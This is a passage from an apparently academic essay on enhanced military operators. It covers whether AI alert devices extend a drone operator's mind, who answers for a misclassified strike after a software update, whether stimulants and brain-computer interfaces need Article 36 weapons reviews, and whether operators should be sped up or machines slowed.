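*Cyborg Soldiers* (Lubell and Al-Khateeb, 2022) describes a hypothetical interface that would integrate human and AI capacities closely enough to test these conditions. The interface would send what a soldier's eyes register to an AI system, which would look for threats and alert the soldier's brain to any the soldier had not consciously noticed. The paper compares this to a comrade shouting "enemy to your left", except that the warning would come from inside the soldier's head. The soldier might turn and fire by instinct. Suppose the operator watching the truck beside the farmhouse has such a device.

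A device that the operator wears on every shift could meet the availability condition. Taking it off afterwards would not matter, since Inga cannot use her memory while asleep either. Frequent jamming, or a different headset every week, would count against it. An implant would be harder to lose, but Clark does not think implants are automatically better integrated than things people use through their senses and hands. He told David Maclean, in IAI's *Where Is My Mind?*, that integration depends on whether the biological and artificial parts work together without too much conscious effort.

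The operator has easy access to the alert because it appears automatically. The operator may have no way to learn what caused it, but people cannot inspect the workings of their own eyesight either. Operators do not have the same access to information that a device filters out. In the earlier example, the filter hid a patrol's note about a truck delivering vegetables, so it would be odd to say that the operator had known this all along.

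Trust is the hardest condition to reconcile with the law. Otto relies on what is written in his notebook without checking it, but attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. An operator who accepts every alert may therefore meet the trust condition for an extended mind while breaching a legal duty. One who checks every alert is treating the device as an adviser. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly argues that people should not automatically accept what large language models produce, so a well-used model is "consulted, not extended".

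The conflict is weaker than this suggests, because people trust their eyes but still look twice before shooting. In the interview with Maclean, Clark described the necessary trust more cautiously, saying that the person has to know roughly how reliable a resource is and how to combine it with other knowledge. An operator could rely on the alert in open country and check it near houses. But a second look through the same device may repeat the error, so the operator would need an independent check, such as the unprocessed picture. Lubell and Al-Khateeb also think it unrealistic to expect soldiers to question a system designed to make them react faster.

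Clark and Chalmers considered a further condition, that the person consciously accepted the information in the past. Otto wrote his own notebook entries, but an operator has probably never seen the pictures engineers used to train the classifier. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether to require this, because people may also acquire ordinary beliefs without noticing.

### From the device's label to the operator's decision

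*AI as IA* (2025) considers an argument about Theodore, a man who consults an AI adviser on ethical questions. The argument is that if the adviser has become an extension of his mind, he is reasoning authentically when it reasons. A military version would say that processing is part of a person's thinking if it plays the right role and meets the conditions, and that the alert device's processing does so. It would also say that whatever a person's own thinking decides is that person's own decision. The device's label and the strike that follows from it would then be the operator's own decisions.

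The claim about authorship is the weakest part of the argument. People do not author their hallucinations or intrusive thoughts, though these happen in their own heads. Even if the classifier were as much a part of the operator as the visual cortex, a wrong label from it might be more like a hallucination than a decision.

Whether the device meets the conditions may also change over time, and a device that learns can become a better candidate for an extended mind. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) proposes three criteria for an AI system to become part of someone's thinking: the person and the system adapt to each other, the system does the same job as a mental function, and the two are causally connected. A classifier that learned from one operator's corrections, while the operator learned its weaknesses, would fit this description well. If the classifier learned from a thousand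 other operators, its reliability could change without this operator knowing. Operators may also lose the skill the device takes over, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists among the dangers of adaptive AI. If they can no longer recognize a truck unaided, they cannot check the alert.

A remote update is like someone rewriting Otto's notebook overnight. The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected to the extended mind partly because other people can sabotage external tools. Clark replies that if Otto noticed tampering and became cautious, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. Clark's test is how much people actually guard against deception, not how easily someone could deceive them. On this view, if Otto noticed nothing, the notebook would remain part of his mind and the forger's entry would become his belief. An operator could acquire a contractor's new settings in the same way. They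 would be part of the operator's thinking only because nobody had mentioned them, and the operator would not have endorsed them.

The armed force's control over the device raises a different problem. Keith Butler, another critic, argued that external tools are not part of the mind because the brain always has the final say. Clark answers that stored memories never have the final say either, and that a person without them would be reduced to almost nothing. This is a good reply to Butler, but it does not cover a device that an air force can retune or switch off, because nobody else has that kind of routine control over a person's memory.

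If the device is part of the operator's mind, retuning it is more like altering a person than servicing equipment. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that disrupting a system people reason with needs a proportionate justification, even if the system only supports their thinking. An air force that held operators responsible for the device as part of their minds would have to accept limits on how it changed the device.

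### The coupling objection

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject the extended mind at an earlier point. They hold that something does not become part of a mind just by being coupled to it, however closely. A mathematician may need a pencil to finish a proof, but the pencil is not doing mathematics. Many philosophers accept that thinking depends heavily on a person's surroundings but deny that the surroundings are part of the mind. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* calls this view embedded cognition, as opposed to extended cognition.

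Clark answers that he never claimed the notebook could think by itself. A single neuron can't think either, but neurons are parts of a mind because of what they do in the whole system. This reply shows that the pencil example caricatures his view, but it doesn't settle how large a role something must play to be part of a mind.

Adams and Aizawa suggest two ways to draw the boundary between a mind and its tools, one of which depends on meaning. They argue that words on a page have meaning only by convention, whereas thoughts have meaning without it. Clark replies that people can reason by picturing a Venn diagram, where the meaning of the overlap is also a convention. Adams and Aizawa admit it is unclear how much of a thought process must have meaning of its own.

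They also argue that brains and tools work too differently for one science to cover both. Human memory shows patterns that notebooks and photo albums do not, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list. Clark thinks the mechanisms inside the brain may differ just as much. For him, it is enough that information from the notebook guides Otto's reasoning and behavior as a memory would.

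Clark's replies make it hard to exclude a device from the mind just because it is outside the skull. But in targeting, differences between how the device and the brain work matter whichever side is right about the mind. One image classifier mistook huskies for wolves because of the snow in the pictures, an error few people would make. An operator who experienced such a classifier's output as ordinary sight would be watching for the errors of human vision and could miss the classifier's.

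### Two members, or a human inside a machine

An extended mind belongs to one person, while a joint agent has two members with aims of their own, like two people carrying a sofa. Suppose the device labels a truck as military and the operator doubts the label. If the device is part of the operator's mind, this is like doubting one's own memory. If the operator and device form a joint agent, two members disagree and need a way to settle it.

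According to the philosopher Michael Bratman's influential account, people act together when each intends that they do so and adjusts their plans to the other's. A target classifier has no such intentions. An AI agent that made plans and revised them when the operator objected would come closer to meeting these conditions, but a court could still punish only the operator.

Thinking of the operator and device as a team helps find certain errors. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* recommends judging the collaboration as a whole, because the combined result can be wrong even when each member acts correctly. Suppose the designers set the device to flag any vehicle with a 30% chance of being military, because they expect operators to check. The operators approve almost every alert, because they have heard that the device is accurate. Each policy would be reasonable if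 the belief behind it were true, but nobody is checking the targets.

In other designs, the operator may extend the machine, rather than the other way around. Smart, Clowes and Clark describe a similar problem in *ChatGPT, extended* (2025), which discusses a chatbot they built to answer questions using 58 of Clark's publications. They compare the chatbot to Otto and its database to his notebook. But Otto opens his notebook himself, whereas a separate app retrieved the passages and passed them to the language model. They ask why the app should count as part of the model's extended system when the model could equally be part of the app's. They conclude that the chatbot probably does not qualify as an extended system, although not all three agree on how much this problem matters.

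The same question applies to an alert that the operator never requested. Smart and colleagues allow that a helper might still extend Otto's mind by monitoring him and anticipating what he needs. A closed-loop device monitors its user, so it could extend the operator's mind in the same way if it served the operator's needs. It would be a weaker candidate if it supplied whatever the high command wanted the operator to notice.

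*Extended Cognition and the Internet* describes the reverse arrangement, in which a human extends a machine's cognition. DARPA's threat-warning system was close to this, since the software chose the images and used the operator's brain responses to sort them. A gun triggered by those responses would be closer still. Saying that a human decided to fire it because a human brain was involved would be like saying that Otto's notebook makes his decisions.

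Some cases fall between these descriptions. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) use "midtended" for hybrid processes that a person neither directs wholly from within nor extends into an outside tool in the usual way. An alert that helps to form the operator's intention to fire might be one example. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) likewise treats thinking shared with tools as a matter of degree, but a court still has to reach a verdict on a person.

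### Who answers for the device's mistakes?

Deciding where the mind ends would not settle who is responsible. A driver with an undiagnosed brain tumor is not to blame for failing to see a pedestrian, although the failure happened inside the driver's head. But if a driver knows the brakes are worn and they cause a crash, the driver is to blame even though the brakes are not part of the driver's mind.

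An honest mistake usually defeats a charge of intentionally attacking civilians, whether it began in the operator's brain or in the device. This is so even on one reading of the extended mind, which treats the device's mistakes as the operator's own and makes the operator answerable for all of them. For a charge of negligence, the court would ask whether the operator relied on the device carelessly, as it could with any tool.

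Prosecutors might also use the theory to argue that if Otto knows the address before he looks it up, an operator knows everything stored in the device, including evidence that a truck is civilian. This argument should fail because the Rome Statute requires awareness, and Clark accepts that conscious states may depend on the brain alone.

On the other reading, the operator, the developer and the commander share responsibility. Lubell and Al-Khateeb worry that a soldier could become a conduit for the AI system's decisions, technically in the loop but with little time to question them. They think that if commanders interfere, this could reduce the soldier's culpability and increase their own. A commander who receives data from soldiers' brains might be expected to notice signs of an impending crime. One who can stimulate those brains or send data to them may be as responsible as someone who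 gives a direct order.

This reading fits the facts of a complex weapon better, but it can leave nobody to hold accountable. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as part of the self, warns that responsibility becomes hard to locate and contest when people hand over judgments about what to believe to a system they can't inspect. If ten people each contribute a small error, a tribunal may find that none of them did anything punishable. Tracing would also fail if none of them understood the whole device.

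### A wrong label after an update

Suppose the operator has worn the alert device for six months. It detects 90% of military trucks and wrongly flags 4% of civilian ones, and one truck in five in the area is military. Among 1,000 trucks, it would flag 180 of the 200 military ones and 32 of the 800 civilian ones. About 85% of its alerts would be right, and the operator has learned to trust it about that much.

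One night a contractor installs an update trained partly on footage from another region, where long loads under tarpaulins were usually rockets. The device now flags 12% of civilian trucks, which produces 96 false alerts among the same 1,000 trucks. Only about 65% of its alerts are correct. The contractor sends these test results to the squadron commander, who does not pass them on.

The next day, the truck beside the farmhouse is carrying irrigation pipes under a tarpaulin. The operator feels a jolt of alarm, sees a long shape that seems to explain it, and within the usual forty seconds approves a strike that kills the farmer.

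Clark's two accounts of trust give different answers about whose thinking went wrong. In *Memento's Revenge*, a device can be part of the operator's mind if the operator trusts it unsuspectingly, so the updated classifier still is. The standard in the interview requires the operator to know roughly how reliable the classifier is. The operator no longer knows this, so the classifier is no longer part of the operator's mind. It would be strange if the operator's guilt depended on which account is better, since the operator did and knew the same things on both.

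Investigators would learn more by asking who could have prevented the error.

| What investigators find | Who bears more responsibility |
|---|---|
| The operator had read a warning about the update and did not look at the unprocessed picture | Operator |
| The contractor knew the footage was unsuitable and concealed it | Developer |
| The commander had the test results and kept the crew working as before | Commander |
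| Headquarters made the device more sensitive during the mission | Whoever ordered the change |

In this case, most of the responsibility lies with the commander, who had the figures and could have told the operator, restored the old version or allowed more time. The contractor shares some of it for installing the update before the crew had trained with it. The operator bears little, unless the picture showed something that anyone would have questioned.

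The operator may sincerely tell investigators, "I recognized a rocket launcher." Lubell and Al-Khateeb warn that people may struggle to distinguish data sent to the brain from their own perceptions, and they want training to address this. Designers could also use an alert that cannot be mistaken for sight, such as a tone. The device would then be less like part of the operator's mind, but the operator would know that the alert came from a machine and could check it against the picture.

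## Must soldier enhancements pass a legal weapons review?

The updated classifier went into service even though tests showed it flagged three times as many civilian trucks as before. Many states have a legal duty to review new weapons before using them, and such a review might have stopped the update. Governments disagree on the definitions that determine whether this duty also covers headsets, implants and pills. Under the usual definitions, a device that fires a gun on a signal from the brain needs a review, but a stimulant that could affect every targeting decision probably does not.

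### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would, in some or all circumstances, violate the Protocol or any other international law that binds the state. Reviewers assume normal or expected use, so a rifle does not fail review just because a soldier could murder a prisoner with it. They can also approve a weapon with conditions, such as using it only away from towns.

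The duty binds states that have joined the Protocol. Koecke considers it arguably part of customary law, which would extend it to other states. The United States has not joined but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner cite a Defense Department acquisition directive and the department's Law of War Manual as sources of that policy. Israel, which has not joined either, has raised the possibility of reviewing brain–machine interfaces, according to Moulin's *No More Humans?*, an outline of a research project on enhanced soldiers. Policy reviews can be as thorough as those required by treaty, but unless the duty is customary, a government that has not joined can drop its policy without breaking the law.

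### Weapons, means and methods

The Protocol does not define its three terms, so Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner take working definitions from military manuals and legal commentary. A *weapon*, such as a missile, is something forces use in combat that can injure or kill people, or damage or destroy objects. *Means of warfare* is a broader term that also covers the systems and platforms forces use to attack, such as the drone that carries the missile, and equipment that directly helps deliver force. A *method of warfare* is the way forces fight, from general kinds of operation, such as bombing, to particular tactics, such as striking at night from high altitude.

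Governments define weapons and means of warfare differently. According to Moulin, the US Air Force defines a weapon as a device designed to kill, injure, disable or temporarily incapacitate people, or to have similar effects on property. The United Kingdom treats "weapon" and "means" as equivalent. Germany counts as a means any instrument that isn't a weapon but affects offensive or defensive capacities. A headset that keeps a drone operator attentive could therefore need a review in Germany but not in Britain.

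| Enhancement | A weapon? | A means of warfare? | A method of warfare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulant for a state's own crews | No | Not on most definitions; arguable on Germany's | Possibly, if operations depend on it |
| Stimulation headset | No | Possibly, especially if it is linked to a weapon or targeting software | Possibly, if operations depend on it |
| Passive monitor | No | Not if it serves only medical care; possibly if it changes what operators see or who decides | Possibly, if tactics rely on its readings |
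| BCI that controls a weapon | Usually not by itself | Yes | Possibly, depending on how forces use it |

The brain-computer interface (BCI) is the easiest enhancement to classify. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner regard an interface that steers armed drones as a means of warfare because it is part of a system for attacking. The interface need not be a weapon itself, since the drone's missile does the damage.

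A monitor is harder to classify because its function can change. Lubell and Al-Khateeb think that a device used purely for medical care needs no weapons review, but that one might be necessary if the device can also stimulate the brain. Cyber operations offer a precedent. According to a 2022 post on an ICRC blog, many states now review cyber tools, including some that cause harm only through a chain of effects, but the duty to review doesn't cover tools that only collect information. By analogy, a monitor that records fatigue for a doctor would need no review, while one that hides messages from a tired operator might. The analogy is imperfect because a cyber weapon disrupts the enemy, while the monitor changes what a state's own operator sees.

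Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner say that drugs given to a state's own forces are clearly not weapons, because the drugs themselves do not injure the enemy or destroy anything. They leave open whether drugs can be methods of warfare, since an enhancement can become a method once it is an integral part of offensive activity. Suppose an air force planned a campaign around 35-hour bombing missions that crews could complete only on stimulants. The stimulants would then be as much a part of its way of fighting as the tanker aircraft that refuel the bombers. Germany's definition of methods would make this argument easier, because it includes doctrines meant to protect the country's own military capacities.

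Even then, a state could argue that its go pills are not "new". The US Air Force issued them long before the Protocol existed. A country introducing them for the first time would find that argument harder to make.

### Is the soldier part of the weapon?

*Enhanced Warfighters* (Lin, Mehlman and Abney, 2013) suggests that lawyers could treat all soldiers as weapons, enhanced or not. It concedes that enhancements usually do not harm others directly, so Article 36 does not obviously apply. But people would reasonably worry if an army sent a "war-rhino" into a city, because the animal might charge a child. If the rhino needs a review, the paper argues, so does a human altered to have fangs and four muscular arms. Autonomous robots need one too, and a person could become a robot by replacing one body part at a time. The paper finds it simpler to count the human as a weapon from the start, because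 no single implant or pill marks the point at which the human becomes one.

The argument from small steps proves little, as its proponents partly admit. Nobody can name the hair whose loss makes a man bald, but bald men still differ from men with full heads of hair. The comparison with the rhino leaves out a soldier's ability to understand the rule against attacking children and to answer for breaking it. Sharma and Jha (2025), in *Super Soldiers*, cite the arms researcher Vincent Boulanin's objection that the word "weapon" refers only to objects. They also warn that soldiers classified as weapons might lose the protection that the Geneva Conventions give to people who are out of the fight. Sharp (2022), in *Cognitively Enhanced Humans as Both Warfighters and Weapons of War*, adds that other states might see such a weapon as a threat and act in self-defense. And if reviewers decided that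 a soldier was unlawful, the army could hardly dispose of him as it would a faulty shell.

Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner avoid these problems by separating the person from the technology. An artificial arm with a built-in gun can be a weapon, but the person wearing it is not one. They accept that future technology may make the two harder to separate.

Lubell and Al-Khateeb think that concentrating on physical separation misses a harder problem. A BCI that scans for threats can help form an intention, whereas a weapon is usually thought of as a tool that serves one. UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (2026), a conference summary from the UN's disarmament research institute, makes the same point, but it is not independent support because Lubell spoke on the panel it summarizes. The objection is a good one. Lubell and Al-Khateeb discuss only interfaces, but it also applies to drugs, since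 pills are easy to separate from a soldier and can still affect an intention as much as an implant does.

Luke Chircop and Rain Liivoja propose a test based on agency. As Moulin quotes them, soldiers on drugs would become weapons only if the drug turned them into automatons, unable to exercise free will. The threshold is lower for devices, and a robotically enhanced soldier becomes part of a means of warfare once integrated with a weapon "to any extent". Implanted electrodes meet this threshold because it is difficult to separate the soldier from the system. Moulin objects that interfaces are more varied than this suggests, since some are only partly invasive and others stimulate the brain as well as recording from it.

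More fundamentally, ease of removal has little to do with the danger to civilians. If a headset and an implant controlled the same gun with the same error rate, civilians would be in equal danger from both. The test for drugs is also so demanding that an ordinary dose of modafinil or dextroamphetamine would fall far short of it.

Koecke argues that someone who controls a gun through a BCI is both a combatant and part of a weapon system. An enemy could fire a captured rifle, she argues, but would need the operator's brain to use a captured BCI system. She prefers the legal scholar Michael Schmitt's definition of "weapon system", which includes the personnel and equipment a weapon needs to work. She rejects a narrower definition that covers only components with a direct damaging effect, because it would treat a hand-held machine gun the same as one spinning on top of a blindly steered vehicle,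 since the bullets are identical.

The same is true of a rifle that unlocks only with its owner's fingerprint, and few people would call the owner a means of warfare. Koecke could reply that a thumb does not sort targets. That works for her reactive system, but not for the active one, in which the operator consciously chooses the target. Her classification has a practical advantage, because it would make reviewers test the operator's responses along with the decoder. But they could do that without deciding that the operator is part of the weapon, just as engineers test cockpits with pilots in them without treating the pilot as a component.

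### The gap for drugs

Suppose operators on a night shift mistake two farmers in every hundred for fighters. In one squadron, new labeling software raises the figure to four. In another, a new pill does the same by making operators surer of their first impressions. Both changes add the same danger to farmers. The state would probably have to review the software because it is part of a targeting system, but under most definitions of a weapon it would not have to review the pill.

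The pill might still be unlawful even if it is not a weapon. Sharma and Jha report Liivoja's view that the law of armed conflict prohibits any enhancement that reduces a soldier's ability to comply with it, such as a drug that makes soldiers more impulsive or less inclined to question an order. Lin and colleagues likewise imagine a "berserker" drug that would be unlawful because it made soldiers attack indiscriminately. But the prohibition does not make anyone test for less dramatic effects, so an air force could break it for years without knowing.

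The duty to take precautions in attack partly fills the gap. A commander who knows that a drug makes crews overconfident should take that into account when planning a strike near a village. The duty works fairly well for fatigue because the roster shows how long a crew has been awake. Overconfidence is harder because neither the commander nor the pilot may notice it, and a squadron can't test the drug's effects on the night of a mission. UNIDIR points out that monitors could make it harder for a commander to plead ignorance.

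Medical regulators, by contrast, approve a medicine after weighing its benefits and risks for patients. Modafinil's original patients had narcolepsy, so approval did not require testing whether they could tell a hoe from a rifle. Flight surgeons try the drug on each pilot beforehand, but they mainly look for side effects that would harm the pilot or the flight.

Rules on soldiers' dignity and health have the same limitation. Hohenlohe-Oehringen (2025), in *Human enhancement in light of classical humanitarian law*, considers it an obvious violation of human dignity to order soldiers to take certain medically unnecessary drugs, or to implant BCIs in them. She accepts minor interventions without lasting harm if they improve the troops' chances of survival, so a go pill could arguably be either a violation or an acceptable intervention. Either way, the rule protects the pilot, and a well-informed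 volunteer unharmed by a drug could still be more dangerous to farmers while taking it.

Lin and colleagues look for a stricter rule in the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological agents that have no peaceful purpose but does not define "biological agent". They suggest that a steroid for building soldiers' strength might qualify, because it would serve hostile purposes indirectly. *Means Methods and Machines* (Mahaseth, 2026) also considers enhancement under this convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The biological convention seems poorly suited to stimulants because, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, people usually assume that it covers substances directed at an enemy. Amphetamine is also a synthetic chemical with accepted medical uses.

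A government could close the gap without deciding whether soldiers are weapons. It could require a review of any prescription drug or device issued to people who select, approve or supervise attacks, if it might change what they perceive, how they judge it or whether they can stop an attack. The United States already reviews weapons even though no treaty requires it to, so it could extend that policy to these drugs and devices. The main drawback would be delay, which matters if crews would be more tired without the drug.

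### What a review should test

Reviewers normally check whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether forces can direct it at lawful targets. The ICRC's guide to reviews, as Koecke describes it, also covers the reliability of the targeting mechanism and whether the weapon allows proportionate attacks. Some scholars would leave out proportionality because it depends on the circumstances of each attack. But reviewers can test whether enhanced operators still notice bystanders and take them into account without having to predict those circumstances.

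Sharma and Jha offer a checklist for reviewing enhancements that covers unnecessary suffering, painful removal, irreversible effects, and permanent psychological harm or disfigurement. These are sensible protections for soldiers, and Hohenlohe-Oehringen gives them some legal support by noting that the Protocol's ban on unnecessary suffering does not exclude a state's own troops. But a drug could pass every check and still make operators worse at recognizing civilians.

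Reviewers therefore need error rates from realistic strike decisions, made by people as tired as the crews who will use the enhancement. Even 300 simulated decisions without a mistake would show only, with about 95% confidence, that the true error rate was below 1%. Showing that it was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 decisions without a mistake, or more than 33 hours at forty seconds each. These figures assume that errors are independent. If ten operators made 300 decisions each, one overconfident person could account for most of the mistakes, so reviewers should look at each operator's results as well as the average.

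Testers should also check whether the operator can veto an attack, which Koecke's reactive BCI did not allow. They could start some simulated attacks on the wrong target and count how often a tired operator stops them in time, since an off button that works in two seconds is of little use if operators take five seconds to realize they need it.

A review of a neural device should include tests of how it fails. UNIDIR's *Neurotechnology Military Domain* (2025) warns that attackers could disable an interface, feed it false signals or cause unwanted movements, and that forces could then lose control of uncrewed systems. Testers should cut the connection, shift the electrodes and inject false signals, checking each time that the weapon holds fire. For a drug, the comparable failures are a missed dose, a double dose and an effect that wears off before the mission ends.

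Training data can cause subtler failures. Lubell and Al-Khateeb worry that software trained only on conflicts in one part of the world might associate certain ethnicities with the enemy. UNIDIR notes that the data used to train neurotechnology often underrepresent groups such as women and older adults, so a device may misread their mental states. A headset tested mainly on young men might fail to detect overload in a woman of fifty. Reviewers should test a device on the people who will wear it, and repeat the tests after any update that changes how it classifies people or targets.

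Implants raise a further problem when soldiers surrender. A captured operator might still be able to call in a strike through an implant, so the captors might be reluctant to treat the operator as harmless. UNIDIR suggests that operators should be able to deactivate such devices and that a reliable third party should verify that the devices are off. Designers would have to include an off switch from the start, because it would be hard to add one after the device is implanted.

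No single profession can carry out all these tests. *New capabilities in warfare* (2013) recommends that developers learn the relevant law and that lawyers learn how forces will actually use a weapon, so that they can write practical guidelines for it. Reviewers of a drug would also need doctors and psychologists who know how to run trials. The reviewers could set conditions, such as allowing a stimulant on the flight home but requiring a second, undrugged person to approve any strike near civilians.

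### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

Recent public guidance on reviewing enhancements comes more from researchers than from defense ministries. UNIDIR's 2026 summary takes the clearest position: the duty to conduct a legal review covers BCIs and related systems that could count as means or methods of warfare. This leaves each government to decide which devices qualify. Hohenlohe-Oehringen, writing in a series from Austria's National Defence Academy, thinks an implant that controls a weapon could be part of a means of warfare. She suggests it could also be a method of warfare, as could an implant that sends information about a soldier's surroundings back to base.

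UNIDIR expects the first realistic uses of military neurotechnology to be in rehabilitation, recruitment and training, not on the battlefield. Many devices could therefore enter military service as medical or training equipment, which needs no weapons review. A headset bought to speed up training could later be used on night missions without anyone treating it as new equipment.

Small Wars Journal (2026) recommends mandatory legal and ethical review of neurotechnology early in research and development. Article 36 already supports early review, because it applies from the study of a weapon onward. Early review matters most for implants, because test subjects may already have the device in their brains by the time an army decides whether to adopt it.

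## Should operators be sped up or machines slowed down?

A weapons review can establish how often an augmented operator makes mistakes, but not whether the operator needed augmenting. Apart from countering fatigue, militaries usually augment operators to make them faster. If software finds and tracks targets faster than a person can follow, the person's approval becomes a formality. A military that wants to keep human control then has to speed up the person or slow down the machine.

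Air forces may meet this problem first with "Loyal Wingmen", armed drones that fly alongside a crewed fighter jet. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (Enemark, Journal of Military Ethics, 2025) describes a US plan for up to five drones per jet. The pilot would not steer the drones but might tell them where to fly and what to look for, then step in if the software chose badly. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, compared the job to a quarterback calling plays. But if a drone rapidly listed targets, including a wrongly tagged civilian aircraft, a pilot in the middle of a fight could easily miss the error. Operators of the Patriot air-defense system have already failed to override it when it identified friendly aircraft as enemies.

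The case for augmentation builds on such failures. People must be able to stop an unlawful attack, and faster machines leave them less time to do it. If armies won't give up the machines for fear of losing to an enemy that keeps them, people will have to think faster. Enemark quotes a 2020 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, predicting that brain-computer interfaces could become "the only way" for humans to stay effectively engaged and keep pace with machines.

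The argument for speeding up operators should interest people who distrust autonomous weapons, because the alternative may be no human at all. Tempest, a fighter that Britain is developing with Italy and Japan, would reportedly use helmet sensors to detect when stress had overwhelmed the pilot, and software could then take over. That might save the aircraft, but it would remove human supervision of its weapons when the decisions were hardest.

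The argument's weakness is that "thinking faster" covers several different activities, and the available drugs and devices speed up only some of them.

### Where the time goes

Deciding whether to strike takes roughly four steps. The operator *perceives* something, such as a figure beside a truck, and *verifies* what it is and who else is nearby. They then *weigh* the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and *act* by approving or refusing the strike. People move back and forth between these steps, but separating them shows where augmentation could save time.

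The times below are invented for a decision that takes ten seconds.

| Step | Time | What a stimulant could do for a tired operator | What a BCI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | 2.0 s | Prevent lapses and late responses | Pick out pictures worth a look, or deliver an alert |
| Verifying | 4.5 s | Restore some accuracy, but perhaps also cut checks short through overconfidence | Very little, since the operator still has to look again or ask someone |
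| Weighing | 2.9 s | No reliable saving | No demonstrated saving |
| Acting | 0.6 s | Restore reactions to nearly their rested speed | Replace the hand movement |

Stimulants mostly reverse the slowing caused by fatigue. They don't reliably make people reason faster, and in some experiments people spent longer on a problem after taking one. Enemark adds that a drug takes time to reach the brain, so taking one when five drones suddenly need attention wouldn't help a pilot in time.

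Suppose an active BCI cuts the last step from 0.6 seconds to 0.2, which is generous because the decoder also needs time. The whole decision then takes 9.6 seconds instead of 10, a saving of 4%. Koecke likewise thinks an active BCI can speed up an attack only "to some extent", since the soldier still has to decide.

Suppose the software makes 5,000 targeting decisions an hour. Working without a break, one operator could review 360 of them (7.2%) by hand or 375 (7.5%) with the BCI. Reviewing all 5,000 would take 13.9 hours by hand and 13.3 with the BCI, so the army would need 14 operators either way. If an alert sent to the brain also halved the time for perceiving, the army would need 12. A single operator reviewing every decision would have 0.72 seconds for each, barely enough time to press the button.

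A reactive BCI could save more time by skipping the verifying and weighing, but then nobody would have reviewed the decision, and adding a review would use up the time saved, as Noll argued.

Fractions of a second matter more when someone has to stop an attack that is already under way. Suppose a missile is three seconds from its target when a child runs into view. The operator needs two seconds to recognize the child and 0.6 to press the abort button, and the missile needs 0.7 to turn away. The total, 3.3 seconds, is too long. The BCI would cut it to 2.9 seconds, soon enough to save the child. This is the strongest argument for the technology, and Enemark accepts it in principle.

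However, controlling the drone from a nearby jet may save more time than the BCI does. A short-range radio link avoids the delay of a satellite link between continents, which Enemark puts at a few seconds. Short links are also harder to jam. An air force could therefore gain much of the humanitarian benefit without a BCI by moving the supervisor closer.

The example also suggests using BCIs only to stop attacks, never to start them. If the decoder misread the pilot, the drone would abandon a lawful strike, which is usually less serious than mistakenly killing someone. But the error would be serious if the drone were defending a ship against a missile.

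### The argument against cyborg pilots

Enemark rejects what he calls cyborg-drone warfare, despite the faster veto. He thinks it would put captured pilots at greater risk and weaken the moral agency of pilots in combat, by which he means their ability to make moral decisions and answer for them.

The argument about capture applies only to implants. A captured pilot might still call in a strike through an implant, so captors might kill the pilot or remove the device by force. Enemark also fears that captors would kill pilots who have no implant, because they couldn't tell who had one.

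Enemark says this undermines the pilot's "noncombatant status". He uses the term in a moral sense, since a prisoner of war legally remains a combatant. The law protects captured soldiers as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Being able to send a signal is not a hostile act, so a pilot with an implant should keep that protection. Enemark's prediction about frightened captors could still come true, because they might not wait to find out whether the pilot meant to use the implant.

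Engineers could lower the risk by making the drones ignore the pilot's commands once the ejection seat fires, but this would work only if the captors knew about it and believed it. Enemark himself accepts that a strong enough jamming signal would remove the threat. The simplest remedy is to replace the implant with a headset, which captors can take away, although a headset picks up weaker signals because they have to pass through the skull. The danger of capture is therefore a good reason to avoid implants, but not BCIs in general.

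The argument about moral agency also applies to headsets. Enemark imagines a drone's software sending data straight into the pilot's brain, bypassing the eyes and ears. The pilot would come to feel "at one" with the software and could no longer make sense of the idea of overriding it. The human would then have no independent influence over the weapon. Enemark cites Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, who liken such a soldier to a minotaur, a human body with a nonhuman head.

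This is possible but speculative. The evidence from existing interfaces is mixed and mostly concerns signals leaving the brain. The paralyzed man with the brain implant usually noticed when his interface made the wrong movement, unless sight and feeling conflicted, but he was judging his own hand, not any targeting data sent to his brain.

An operator who feels at one with a device may also still be able to overrule it, since people sometimes doubt their own memories. An interface that only carried commands from the pilot to the drone, while the drone's reports stayed on a screen, would largely avoid the problem. It would be somewhat slower because the pilot would have to read the screen, but that reading is part of verifying the target and should not be cut to save time.

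Operators can also trust software too much without a brain-computer interface, as the Patriot failures show. Enemark would need to show that such an interface makes this problem worse than an ordinary display does under the same time pressure. He gives a plausible reason to expect that it would, but no measurements.

He recommends requiring that drones remain controllable without brain augmentation, but he also expects that supervising several advanced drones may eventually exceed what an unaided person can do, however good the training and the display. His recommendation would then require fewer drones or slower software. He considers slower software a problem because it could conflict with the need to outpace an enemy. If he is right about BCIs, armed forces would have to accept that military disadvantage.

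### Who sets the pace?

Koecke responds more directly to the claim that faster combat justifies using a reactive BCI. She argues that a ban would bind both sides, so neither would be at a disadvantage. She also argues that armies create the pace of combat through the weapons they choose. An army that adopts a faster weapon therefore can't use the faster fighting as an excuse, just as someone can't rely in court on a problem of their own making.

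The reply about a ban is incomplete, even if everyone obeys the ban. Koecke says a ban would limit both sides to the speed of conscious human decisions or of computers. A computer can already label a picture faster than a person can react to it, so a ban on reactive BCIs would still leave operators competing with faster machines unless states also limited autonomous weapons.

An enemy could also ignore the ban. Davis and colleagues point out that monitoring what a state does to its soldiers in laboratories is hard, and that mutual distrust makes formal arms control even harder. A BCI could be hidden inside an ordinary helmet. They also cite scholars who warn of a security dilemma, in which each side enhances its soldiers because it fears that the other will.

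The rules protecting civilians still apply when the enemy breaks them, so one side's cheating would not entitle the other to fire without checking. But it could affect what is feasible. Koecke's reading allows for this, because she would accept the reactive weapon if military necessity made the alternatives impracticable, and an army losing every exchange to an enemy with faster weapons would claim that necessity.

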